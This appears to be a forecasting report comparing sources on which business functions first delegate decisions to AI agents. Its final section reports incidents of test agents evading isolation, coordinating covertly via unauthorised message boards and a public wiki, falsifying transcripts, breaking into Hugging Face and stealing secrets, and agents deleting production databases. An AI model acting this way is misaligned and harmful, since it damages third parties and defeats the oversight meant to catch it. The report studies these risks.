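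High-stakes financial occupations were the exception, with more action tools than the overall pattern predicted. That pattern is a poor benchmark, because the curve Stein fitted explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many will be far from it. The large number of financial tools is still notable, but it does not show that finance departments use them. One of the most downloaded financial tools, a server for placing trades, had over 80% of its downloads in Cyprus, which looks more like online trading than corporate accounting.

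### Bicycle repairers and pharmacists

The score describes a whole occupation, so it can be badly wrong for a single tool. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, an unofficial compilation of O*NET's ratings, gives the averages below. Its figure for software developers falls within the range calculated above.

| Occupation | Average answer | Score | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
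| Bicycle repairers | 4.79 | 95 | High |
| Chief executives | 4.75 | 94 | High |
| Pharmacists | 4.70 | 93 | High |
| Average occupation | 3.78 | 70 | Medium |
| Software developers | 2.55 | 39 | Low |

Bicycle repairers score slightly higher than chief executives. According to O*NET OnLine's *Bicycle Repairers*, 82% of them said their decisions had very important results. This makes some sense, because a badly fitted brake can kill a rider. But repairers also patch tyre tubes and write service tickets with cost estimates. An agent would be far more likely to write the tickets than fit the brakes, yet a tool for writing tickets would get the same score of 95.

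Pharmacists are a more realistic case because they do more of their work on a computer. They check whether prescriptions are safe, but Virginia Career VIEW, a careers website that uses O*NET's data, also lists updating the pharmacy's databases and publishing educational information among their tasks. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support the less important tasks. For instance, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The count of high-stakes tools is therefore likely to be too high, at least among public tools.

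In software, where agents are most common, the score probably errs in the other direction and would lead a forecaster to underestimate the stakes. A tool that changes a bank's live system would score 39 if Claude matched it to a developer's task, although a mistake could lock customers out of their accounts. The O*NET question is about the results that decisions *usually* have. Most of a developer's decisions are easy to reverse, but the deleted databases that Stein mentions came from unusual ones.

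Another O*NET question, on how serious a mistake would be if it were hard to correct, comes closer to the definition of a consequential decision. But it also covers the whole occupation, so it would not solve the problem of bicycle repairers, 32% of whom answered "extremely serious". Someone would have to rate each task, or preferably each action. Stein proposes that future studies distinguish actions by how reversible and consequential they are.

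The scores also depend on the last and least reliable step of the matching, where Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on less than 70% of the detailed assignments. Moving a tool from a developer's task to a similar systems administrator's task could change its stakes from low to medium.

### Are published tools an early sign?

Stein argues that published tools reveal trends early. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT after eight months, in August. Similarly, a tool for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April.

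These examples show that public tools can come first. But an amateur can publish a calendar tool within days, while a large company has to test and secure its version before millions of people use it, so the amateur would usually be first even if both had the idea on the same day. Connecting a calendar to an assistant was also an obvious idea that hardly anyone would have needed GitHub to predict.

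The examples also leave out tools that never reached mainstream AI products. In a hypothetical test, a forecaster lists 500 kinds of tool, records which ones developers had published by January 2025, and checks a year later which had reached those products.

| | Reached mainstream products | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published early | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not published early | 5 | 295 | 300 |

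Of the 25 kinds that reached mainstream products, 20 had appeared on GitHub first, but 90% of the kinds published early had not yet reached them. Early publication was still informative, because those kinds were six times as likely to do so as the others (10% against 1.7%). The calendar and Coinbase tools both belong in the top left cell, and that cell alone is not enough to calculate either rate.

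Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six online catalogues of MCP software and found that more than half were invalid or of little value, such as placeholders and abandoned projects. Stein's filters remove many such entries, but their requirement of one GitHub star is easy to meet.

Reaching a mainstream product is also different from delegation. To test whether tools predict where firms delegate decisions, a forecaster would have to rank business functions by the number of action tools published for each by a fixed date, then wait a year or two. An independent survey would then show where firms had begun letting agents act without approval. The tool ranking would have to predict this better than the naive forecast that the functions already ahead will stay ahead, and better than other early signs, including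 company announcements, which Stein rates as equally early.

Even a successful test might not stay valid for long. The share of new servers built with detectable help from AI programming agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. When an agent can write a tool in an afternoon, publishing one takes little effort and is weaker evidence that anyone needs it. Agents may also start to write tools as they need them, without publishing them. The count could then fall while the use of agents rose.

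### A trial with the UK's financial authorities

A trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities covered payment tools. It grew out of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Regulators worry that agents could make cryptocurrency payments on a large scale, with less oversight than bank transfers and fewer ways to reverse a mistake. Claude rated what each server could do with money, based on the server's description.

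| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Read payment information, such as past invoices |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, but not pay |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency |

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein saw a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments. The 1,578 could include servers that only read invoices, because Stein describes the counted servers in one place as able to execute payments and in another as having any payment tools.

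Payment tools grew about 34-fold, but the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. Payment tools therefore seem to have grown about as fast as agent tools in general. A regulator who saw only the payment figures could easily conclude that agents were moving into finance unusually quickly.

Stein's levels of payment autonomy measure how directly a tool can pay, not how much human review payments get. A company could require an employee to approve every transfer by a level 4 tool, or let an agent send customers level 2 payment requests without any review. In the Bank of England's survey, published eight months after the tool data end, no more than 9% of firms used or planned to use agents to initiate payments. This doesn't contradict the tool count, because cryptocurrency developers may have built most of these servers for people with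 no connection to British banks.

The monitor is more useful for deciding where to look. If tools for one kind of payment suddenly multiplied, the Bank could interview the firms most likely to use them or ask AI providers for usage records. Stein recommends this order because counting public tools is cheap and gives an early signal, but reveals little about who uses them. Interviews and surveys identify the users, but months or years later.

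### Downloads, private tools and disputed labels

One user can cause many downloads. A programmer whose system sets up a fresh virtual computer for every test may install the same server hundreds of times a week without giving an agent any real work. A finance team may use a connector inside a chatbot all day and add nothing to the count, because the chatbot's provider installed it. Remote servers also need no download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones firms use routinely.

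This favours software. On Smithery, which records uses and includes remotely hosted servers, IT tools accounted for about 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads. The share outside IT was about twice as large on Smithery. Smithery's users are probably more technical than the average office worker.

The public count excludes tools that companies build for themselves. An insurer, for example, would have no reason to publish the tool that lets its agent settle claims, and would have good security reasons not to. The count is probably least complete for the most consequential decisions, so a lack of public tools for approving loans or dismissing employees is weak evidence that no firm has built them.

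People also often disagreed about which domain a server belonged to. Stein had six people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each label 100 servers without seeing Claude's answers. Their agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. This statistic measures how much a group of labellers agrees beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

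Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Correcting for chance matters here because software is so common. If the labellers chose each domain as often as Claude did, two of them would agree on about 49% of servers by chance, mostly because both chose software. A kappa of 0.32 would then mean that they agreed on about 65% of servers. Eight other people labelled individual tools and reached a higher kappa of 0.57.

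Software would still lead if many labels were wrong, but mislabeling could greatly change the counts for small domains. Claude put 12,004 servers under IT and 201 under education, human resources and training. If 2% of the IT servers belonged in the smaller group, that group would have 441 servers, more than double its current count.

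## Which business functions each source puts first

Sales and marketing comes first when statistical offices count the firms that use AI, and customer service comes first in Microsoft's exposure scores. IT and software come first in most counts of agents. The main exception, the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of financial organisations, put customer service ahead but counted ordinary chatbots as agents.

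The consultancy McKinsey has also surveyed organisations about agents in each function. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people, collected in May and June. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if readers believe that other organisations are already adopting it. But it defines agents fairly strictly, as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously.

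### The rankings side by side

The table covers six functions that at least some of the sources share. The American figures come from Bonney and colleagues, except those below 26%, which are ActiveCampaign's rough comparison. The Spanish figures come from INE, the exposure scores from Tomlinson and colleagues, the tool calls from Anthropic and the downloads from Stein. The McKinsey figures by function come from IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade publication's summary. A dash means no figure matches the function.

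| Function | US firms using AI | Spanish firms using AI | Exposure score | Agents' tool calls | Downloads of agent tools | Organisations scaling agents (McKinsey, a consultancy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and software | 41% | 23% (security only) | 0.29 | Nearly 50% | 92% | 12% |
| Sales and marketing | 52% | 29% | – | A few per cent | 1–2% (sales) | 8% |
| Customer service | – | – | 0.39 | A few per cent | – | 9% |
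| Finance | Under 26% | 19% | 0.23 | A few per cent | 1–2% | 5% (with strategy) |
| Human resources | Under 26% | – | – | – | Under 1% (with education) | 7% |
| Legal | Under 26% | – | – | – | – | 5% (with risk) |

Percentages can be compared within a column but not between columns. For example, the first two columns give shares of the firms that use AI, while McKinsey's percentages are shares of everyone who answered.

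Among the functions with figures, IT is first or second in every column, so a forecaster who had to name one function would have good reason to choose it. The order below IT is much less certain. With 1,719 respondents, each of McKinsey's percentages has a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.8 points, so customer service's one-point lead over sales and marketing may be due to chance, while IT's four-point lead is probably too large for that.

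McKinsey's figures may understate how far ahead software is. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, but only 10% reported scaling agents in software engineering, which McKinsey lists separately from IT. Some organisations may use coding agents mainly in IT or other departments, and some respondents may not have thought of coding tools when asked about agents.

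The ranking also depends on which industries the respondents work in. Respondents in consumer goods and retail most often reported agents in marketing and sales, and those in advanced manufacturing reported them in supply chains and production. Marketing could have ranked closer to IT if the sample had included more retailers. Organisation size matters too, since 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones.

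Knowledge management, which means organising and finding what a company knows, came second in McKinsey's ranking, at 11%. The U.S. Census Bureau has no such category. An agent that searches old contracts all day may never make an important decision, so a function can rank high for agent use even when companies delegate little to agents.

### Usage on three platforms

Anthropic's customers might be unusually interested in programming. Stein collected usage shares from several studies and sorted them by occupation to compare platforms. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in agent that can, for example, book flights.

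| Occupations | Claude API | OpenRouter | Comet | World's workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 51.7% | 58.0% | 30.4% | 1.8% |
| Office and administration | 15.1% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Arts, design and entertainment | 6.3% | 21.5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Science | 4.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Education | 4.1% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Other | 18.1% | 9.5% | 35.6% | 89.4% |

Computing is the largest named group on each platform, not just Anthropic's. On OpenRouter, 17 of the arts' 21.5 percentage points are role-play, which is mostly entertainment. Without role-play, programming's share would be about 70%. But OpenRouter's figures count all the text that models process, and tool calls made up only about 15% of it by late 2025, so much of that programming was probably people asking for code without using an agent.

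Comet, a browser for the general public, has a smaller share of computing use than Claude's ordinary chat product (36.0%), even though Comet can act and a plain chatbot can't. Software's share seems to depend at least as much on whom a product is for as on whether it is an agent. The Comet figures need some caution because they add up to only 84%.

The data from the three platforms don't show how the other functions rank. Sales staff, lawyers, accountants and managers are all in the "other" group. Office and administration combines customer service representatives with payroll and bookkeeping clerks, so the 15.1% on Anthropic's API could be mostly customer service, mostly finance or neither.

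### What people who build agents reported

Finance looks much further along when a source counts agent systems instead of their activity. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. It focused on 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilots. Of the 69 who described what their agent was for, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services (respondents could name several areas).

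Technology and finance differ by only about three systems, too few to rank one above the other. The areas also mix industries with functions, so an agent that answers a bank's customers could count as finance. Four of the researchers worked for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and they circulated the survey partly through professional networks, which may have raised finance's share.

Even so, 44% of systems is much larger than a few per cent of tool calls. The two figures can both be right because a finance agent that makes five calls a day and a coding agent that makes 5,000 each count as one system.

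Most of these agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 builders who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. Just over half of the systems mainly served the organisation's own employees. Several teams chose to start internally because mistakes there do less damage and experts are nearby to catch them. Pan and colleagues do not break these figures down by area, so finance could have almost as many agents as technology but delegate much less to them.

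### A rank correlation worked out by hand

A rank correlation measures how similarly two sources order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version, for n items without ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Only three functions have exact figures in both the Census Bureau's published headline results and McKinsey's survey, and one of them is a loose match, because McKinsey combines strategy with corporate finance.

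| Function | Census rank (AI use) | McKinsey rank (agents) | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Strategy | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| IT | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (3 × 8) = −0.5

This negative correlation covers only three functions, too few to conclude that functions with more AI use have fewer agents. Three functions can be ranked in only six orders, and three of those give a correlation of −0.5 or lower. If McKinsey's ranking were random, it would have a 50% chance of producing a correlation at least this negative.

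The correlation also depends on which functions are compared. If finance, human resources and legal work replace strategy, it is between about 0.6 and 0.9, whatever order those three have in the Census ranking. Both surveys put them below marketing and IT, and that agreement affects the correlation more than the swap at the top does. Even with six functions, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. To learn much from this method, a forecaster would need two sources that both covered all 15 of the Census Bureau's functions.

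### Why firms name marketing while agents work in software

The Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, and Anthropic counts actions by agents. McKinsey counts organisations, as the Bureau does, but its survey is about agents. Comparing the three can show roughly where the disagreement comes from.

In the Census survey, 0.8 times as many firms use AI in IT as in sales and marketing. In McKinsey's survey, 1.5 times as many organisations are scaling agents in IT as in sales and marketing. In Anthropic's records, software has about ten times as many tool calls as sales, if sales accounts for 5% of calls. So the ratio of IT or software to sales roughly doubles when the count covers agents instead of AI in general, and grows another six or seven times when it covers actions instead of organisations.

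Most of the disagreement therefore comes from counting actions, because software work involves long chains of small steps that raise its count. Firm size probably explains some of the first change, since McKinsey's respondents work for much larger organisations than most firms in the Census survey. The smallest firms rarely have an IT department for an agent to work in.

Chatbot use is also much more evenly spread across business functions than agent use. TechInformed reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for companies, used it for documentation or technical writing at least once in a week. Nearly half used it for technical digital work, and large shares used it for sales and marketing, legal work, or finance and tax. A firm can therefore accurately report using AI in all of these functions without using an agent in any of them.

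McKinsey's column is the closest match in the table for forecasting the first date, when a given share of firms delegates to agents. It does not cover the two later links in the chain, which are whether anyone approves the agents' actions and how much the decisions matter.

### Testing explanations for early delegation

A forecaster who knew why software was ahead could predict which function would follow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists two traits of a task that should affect how people delegate it: how easily someone can verify the result and whether the action can be reversed. Low liability and easy access to the necessary systems could also explain software's lead. Editing code has all four advantages, so it can't show which of them matter, and other kinds of work are a better test. The entries in the middle columns below are rough judgements.

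| Work | Easy to check first | Easy to undo | Low liability | Easy to reach | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test copy of code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software has nearly half of Anthropic's tool calls |
| Publishing adverts | No | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | 8% of organisations are scaling agents in marketing and sales |
| Answering customers | Partly | No | It depends | Yes | 16% of UK financial firms use agents for this |
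| Sending payments | Partly | Often not | No | Often not | At most 9% of UK financial firms do this or plan to |
| Screening job applicants | No | Partly | No | Yes | 7% of organisations are scaling agents in human resources |

Agents are less common in marketing than in IT, even though adverts are reversible, low in liability and easy to reach, so those properties don't seem to be enough. Adverts can't be checked quickly, because nobody knows whether a campaign worked until the sales figures arrive. This is some evidence that quick checks matter, though it rests on one comparison in a consultancy's survey.

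The interviews by Pan and colleagues support the same explanation. Teams with coding agents could compile the code and run automatic tests, but most other teams had no equivalent checks. Teams that built AI agents for insurance work sometimes learned of a mistake only when it cost money or delayed a patient's approval. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

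But checking does not explain where firms use agents at all. Of the 31 builders who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to judge the output, yet they had deployed the agents. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings, predicting that agents in finance will keep becoming more capable while their autonomy levels off where firms can no longer verify what they do, and sooner for higher-stakes tasks. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, but it fits the British banks, where most firms have agents and few give them broad autonomy.

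Reversibility seems to matter within functions as well as between them. In one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the agent investigated technical faults but could only read the live systems and write a bug report for an engineer. In another, engineers carried out the agent's recommendations themselves. Both agents belong to IT, the leading function, but neither could do what the hypothetical retailer's server agent does. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) similarly recommends that banks let AI execute decisions alone only if they are easy to verify, reversible and bounded. It finds that full delegation is still rare for the most important decisions.

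The evidence is mixed on how much liability holds back agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says a company's lawyers may be unable to approve an agent if they can't work out who is legally responsible for what it does. It cites a developer that warned investors of possible claims for harm by its agents "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". But of the 29 builders who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, 17% put compliance first, and only 3% put governance first, a category that includes liability. These builders had all deployed their agents already, so the sample excludes projects that lawyers stopped and probably understates how much liability matters.

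The best evidence from a change over time is for access. Codex's share of the AI output of OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. The staff had a suitable tool, training and no limits on use, while legal work had become no easier to check or undo. Elsewhere, access can be a serious obstacle. Older systems and existing security rules forced five of the 20 interviewed teams to limit what their agent did or where they deployed it. Access can also depend on other companies' permission, and some banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts.

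On this evidence, where people use agents probably depends more on access, while how much the agents may do alone depends more on how easily people can check and undo their work. If so, finance and human resources departments could adopt agents quickly but be slow to let them work alone.

### The Utah pilot, where permission set the date

In regulated work, when agents arrive may not depend on any of these four factors. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI would issue new acne prescriptions in Utah. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate.

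State rules were an obstacle, so Utah relaxed them for this product alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch and covers only the services in the company's proposal. Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
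| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand | No |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Yes |
| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Yes |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the first stage began on the day of the announcement, 2 November was the earliest date the AI could have issued a prescription without prior approval, and 28 December is the earliest the third stage could begin. A reader could calculate the earliest date of delegation from these terms, but not from any of the six rankings.

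The agreement forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service, so low liability can't explain the timing. A licensed physician's name also has to be on every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Reversibility did affect which treatment came first, because the office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Nolla's AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or refer severe cases, minors and pregnant patients. These limits make it debatable whether most of its decisions are consequential.

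Few of the sources could have helped anyone foresee this. The EU survey leaves out health care. The Census Bureau's survey includes it, but a clinic would report a prescribing system under a broad function such as providing services. Stein found medical tools that process images but do not authorise prescriptions, and Anthropic had not observed Claude authorising drug refills. The exposure scores came closest. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising refills as fully exposed and thought extra software could speed up prescribing for allergies. A forecaster could have taken this as a sign that AI prescribing was feasible, but not that it would begin with acne in Utah in 2026.

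Public records gave a better warning. In January 2026, nine months before Nolla's announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) made public a pilot in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions. New prescriptions were a natural next step, but the state could have stopped at renewals or chosen another condition, so that step looks more predictable in hindsight than it was.

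The renewal pilot was harder to predict. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of that agreement only afterwards, and an outside forecaster could hardly have known sooner than the board that licenses the state's doctors. For lending, hiring and medicine, a list of the exemptions that regulators have granted or are considering would probably be more useful than another exposure score. It would help little with IT or marketing, where firms rarely need permission.

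### A combined estimate for IT and marketing

A forecaster can use McKinsey's figures to fill in a little more of the chain from AI use to consequential delegation. The estimate below multiplies the four shares in that chain for each function.

| Term | IT | Sales and marketing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in the function | 7.4% | 9.4% | Census survey |
| Of those, using agents | 30% | 16% | Illustrative, set to match McKinsey's ratio of 12 to 8 |
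| Of those, without prior approval | 40% | 40% | Illustrative |
| Of those, where decisions matter | 30% | 30% | Illustrative |
| Firms delegating consequential decisions | 0.27% | 0.18% | Product |

The last two shares are the same for both functions because no source measures them by function. IT therefore comes first by about 1.5 to 1, the same as its lead in agents. The absolute levels of the results are not meaningful, since doubling either of those shares in both columns would double both results and leave the order unchanged.

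Sales and marketing would overtake IT if either share were about one and a half times as high there as in IT. For the share that lets agents act without approval, that would mean 59% in sales and marketing and 40% in IT. The Bank of England's results don't rule this out, because between 28% and 88% of British financial firms with agents seem to let them take at least some decisions without approval. IT's lead in agents is also uncertain. If 30% of AI users in each function had agents, sales and marketing would come first with 0.34%.

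There is even less evidence about the share of firms where the agent's decisions matter, and that share could differ most between the two functions. An agent in a marketing department might schedule social media posts, or it might set prices and grant discounts. If the decisions matter at only 5% of the firms that delegate in sales and marketing, the function's total falls to 0.03%, one-ninth of IT's. If they matter at 50%, the total rises to 0.30%, which is higher than IT's.

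## Where misbehaviour by agents surfaces first

An agent misbehaves when it does something that its user, its operator or the law does not allow, either by error or because it pursues an unintended goal. The misbehaviour surfaces when the public learns of it, which may be much later or never. The first public report may therefore come from a different function than the one where agents first misbehaved, and the first serious harm may happen in a third.

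These dates can be far apart even within one case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the misbehaviour to 12 May, when an agent left an unauthorised note for other agents. Agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The public first learned of an intrusion from Hugging Face on 16 July, 65 days after the note.

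### From an agent's action to a known case

The number of cases that the public can expect to hear about in a function is a product:

known cases = agent actions × share taken without approval × chance of misbehaviour per unapproved action × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Actions, approval and misbehaviour determine how many cases happen, only some of which become public, depending on detection and disclosure. The table uses invented numbers for one year.

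| | Software | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share taken without approval | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of misbehaviour per unapproved action | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Real cases** | **50** | **200** |
| Chance that someone detects a case | 80% | 5% |
| Chance that someone discloses a detected case | 30% | 10% |
| **Known cases** | **12** | **1** |

Hiring has four times as many cases of misbehaviour as software, but one twelfth as many become public. Each action is more likely to involve misbehaviour in hiring because one action can be a whole decision, such as rejecting an applicant on illegal grounds, while most actions in software are small edits. But a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason, and an employer that discovers the fault may fix it quietly. A case has a 24% chance of becoming public in software (80% × 30%) and a 0.5% chance in hiring,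 so hiring would need 48 times as many cases as software for the same number to become public.

The order in which first cases appear also reverses. If cases occur at random through the year, the average wait for the first real case is about two days in hiring and a week in software. The average wait for the first publicly known case is a year in hiring and a month in software. There is a 37% chance that none of the 200 real hiring cases becomes public during the year.

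The formula leaves out misbehaviour that a person approved without reading. It also treats detection as independent of what the agent does, although an agent can tamper with the records that people would use to catch it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, so the business function involved was an AI developer's own research. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read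 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the case first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous agent system, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI came forward five days later. By its own account, its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, gives a different version, in which OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents. If that is right, OpenAI might have found out much later had the agents attacked a company with weaker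 security.

Some OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff looked into a security alert and decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July still did not know about the message board. To catch a problem like this, someone has to notice it, understand it and tell a colleague who can act on it.

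The agents made detection harder. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

Outsiders uncovered another episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes traces on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted posts because the German wiki kept its edit history. They would not have found the messages if the agents had exchanged them in a private system.

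California's lawsuit also provides a rare figure for how often known incidents are disclosed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. On these figures, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. If it had detected only half of all such incidents, the public would know of about one in six.

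This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and it concerns only one company. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and created a disclosure framework, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

### Tests by the British government and Anthropic

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during one of the institute's routine cybersecurity evaluations, according to its *Incident Report*. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer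 refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI reported the incident on 4 August, a week after detecting it. In October, it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. A public body whose job is to find risks in AI models has less reason than a company to keep such an incident quiet, so a week is probably close to the fastest disclosure a forecaster can expect.

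The unauthorised actions happened in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. That rate can't be applied to ordinary firms because AISI gave the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards. The case also shows how much a count depends on its unit. A database would probably record one incident, while a researcher could just as reasonably count 10 runs or 19 actions.

Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. These reports came within weeks of OpenAI's admission. The cluster of cases in summer 2026 does not prove that agents misbehaved more than in spring, because one company's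 disclosure may well have led others to check their own records.

### Deletions and outages at ordinary firms

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption. PocketOS later recovered the data. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post on X on 25 April 2026. The company was almost certain to notice that its database was missing, but disclosure depended on Crane, who as founder could presumably post without asking anyone.

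An incident involving an agent at Amazon became public through a leak. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, about a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025 that involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Amazon had an internal report on the cause but never published it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes Amazon's reply that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. Amazon adds that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

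Both accounts may be partly right, since a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it to do harm. Whether that counts as misbehaviour depends on whether Amazon's staff allowed the action or merely failed to prevent it.

People also blame agents for things they did not do. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of 253 agent incidents, mentions a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

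### Which source would have pointed there

| Case | Kind of work | Who disclosed it first | Best earlier pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | AI developer's security test | The victim | Risky calls in Anthropic's records |
| Posts on the German wiki | AI developer's research | Outside researchers | None |
| AISI's test | Government security test | The tester | Risky calls in Anthropic's records |
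| Amazon outage | IT operations | Unnamed insiders | Software's lead in agent activity |
| PocketOS deletion | IT operations | The founder | Software's lead in agent activity |

The Amazon and PocketOS cases happened in software work. A forecaster would have picked out software from counts of tool calls and tool downloads, where it is far ahead, but not from the U.S. Census Bureau's ranking, which puts sales and marketing first.

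Anthropic's records contained the best advance sign that agents would misbehave in security tests. Anthropic believed that many of the riskiest calls in those records came from such tests, and agents in security tests later broke into real companies. A careful forecaster might have discounted the calls because they seemed to come from tests. Leaving out tests still makes sense when estimating what firms delegate, but it is a mistake when estimating where agents will do harm.

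No survey of firms could have singled out OpenAI, because statistical offices publish totals for whole industries. Those totals count an AI laboratory as one firm that uses AI, the same as any company whose programmers have an AI assistant. Weighting firms by employment would not help much. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents, and the number of agents a company runs cannot be inferred from the size of its staff.

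Surveys and tool counts measure, at best, how much freedom people give to agents. Even a perfect forecast of delegation would not have predicted the break-in, because nobody had delegated those actions. The agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by circumventing the controls meant to keep them off it.

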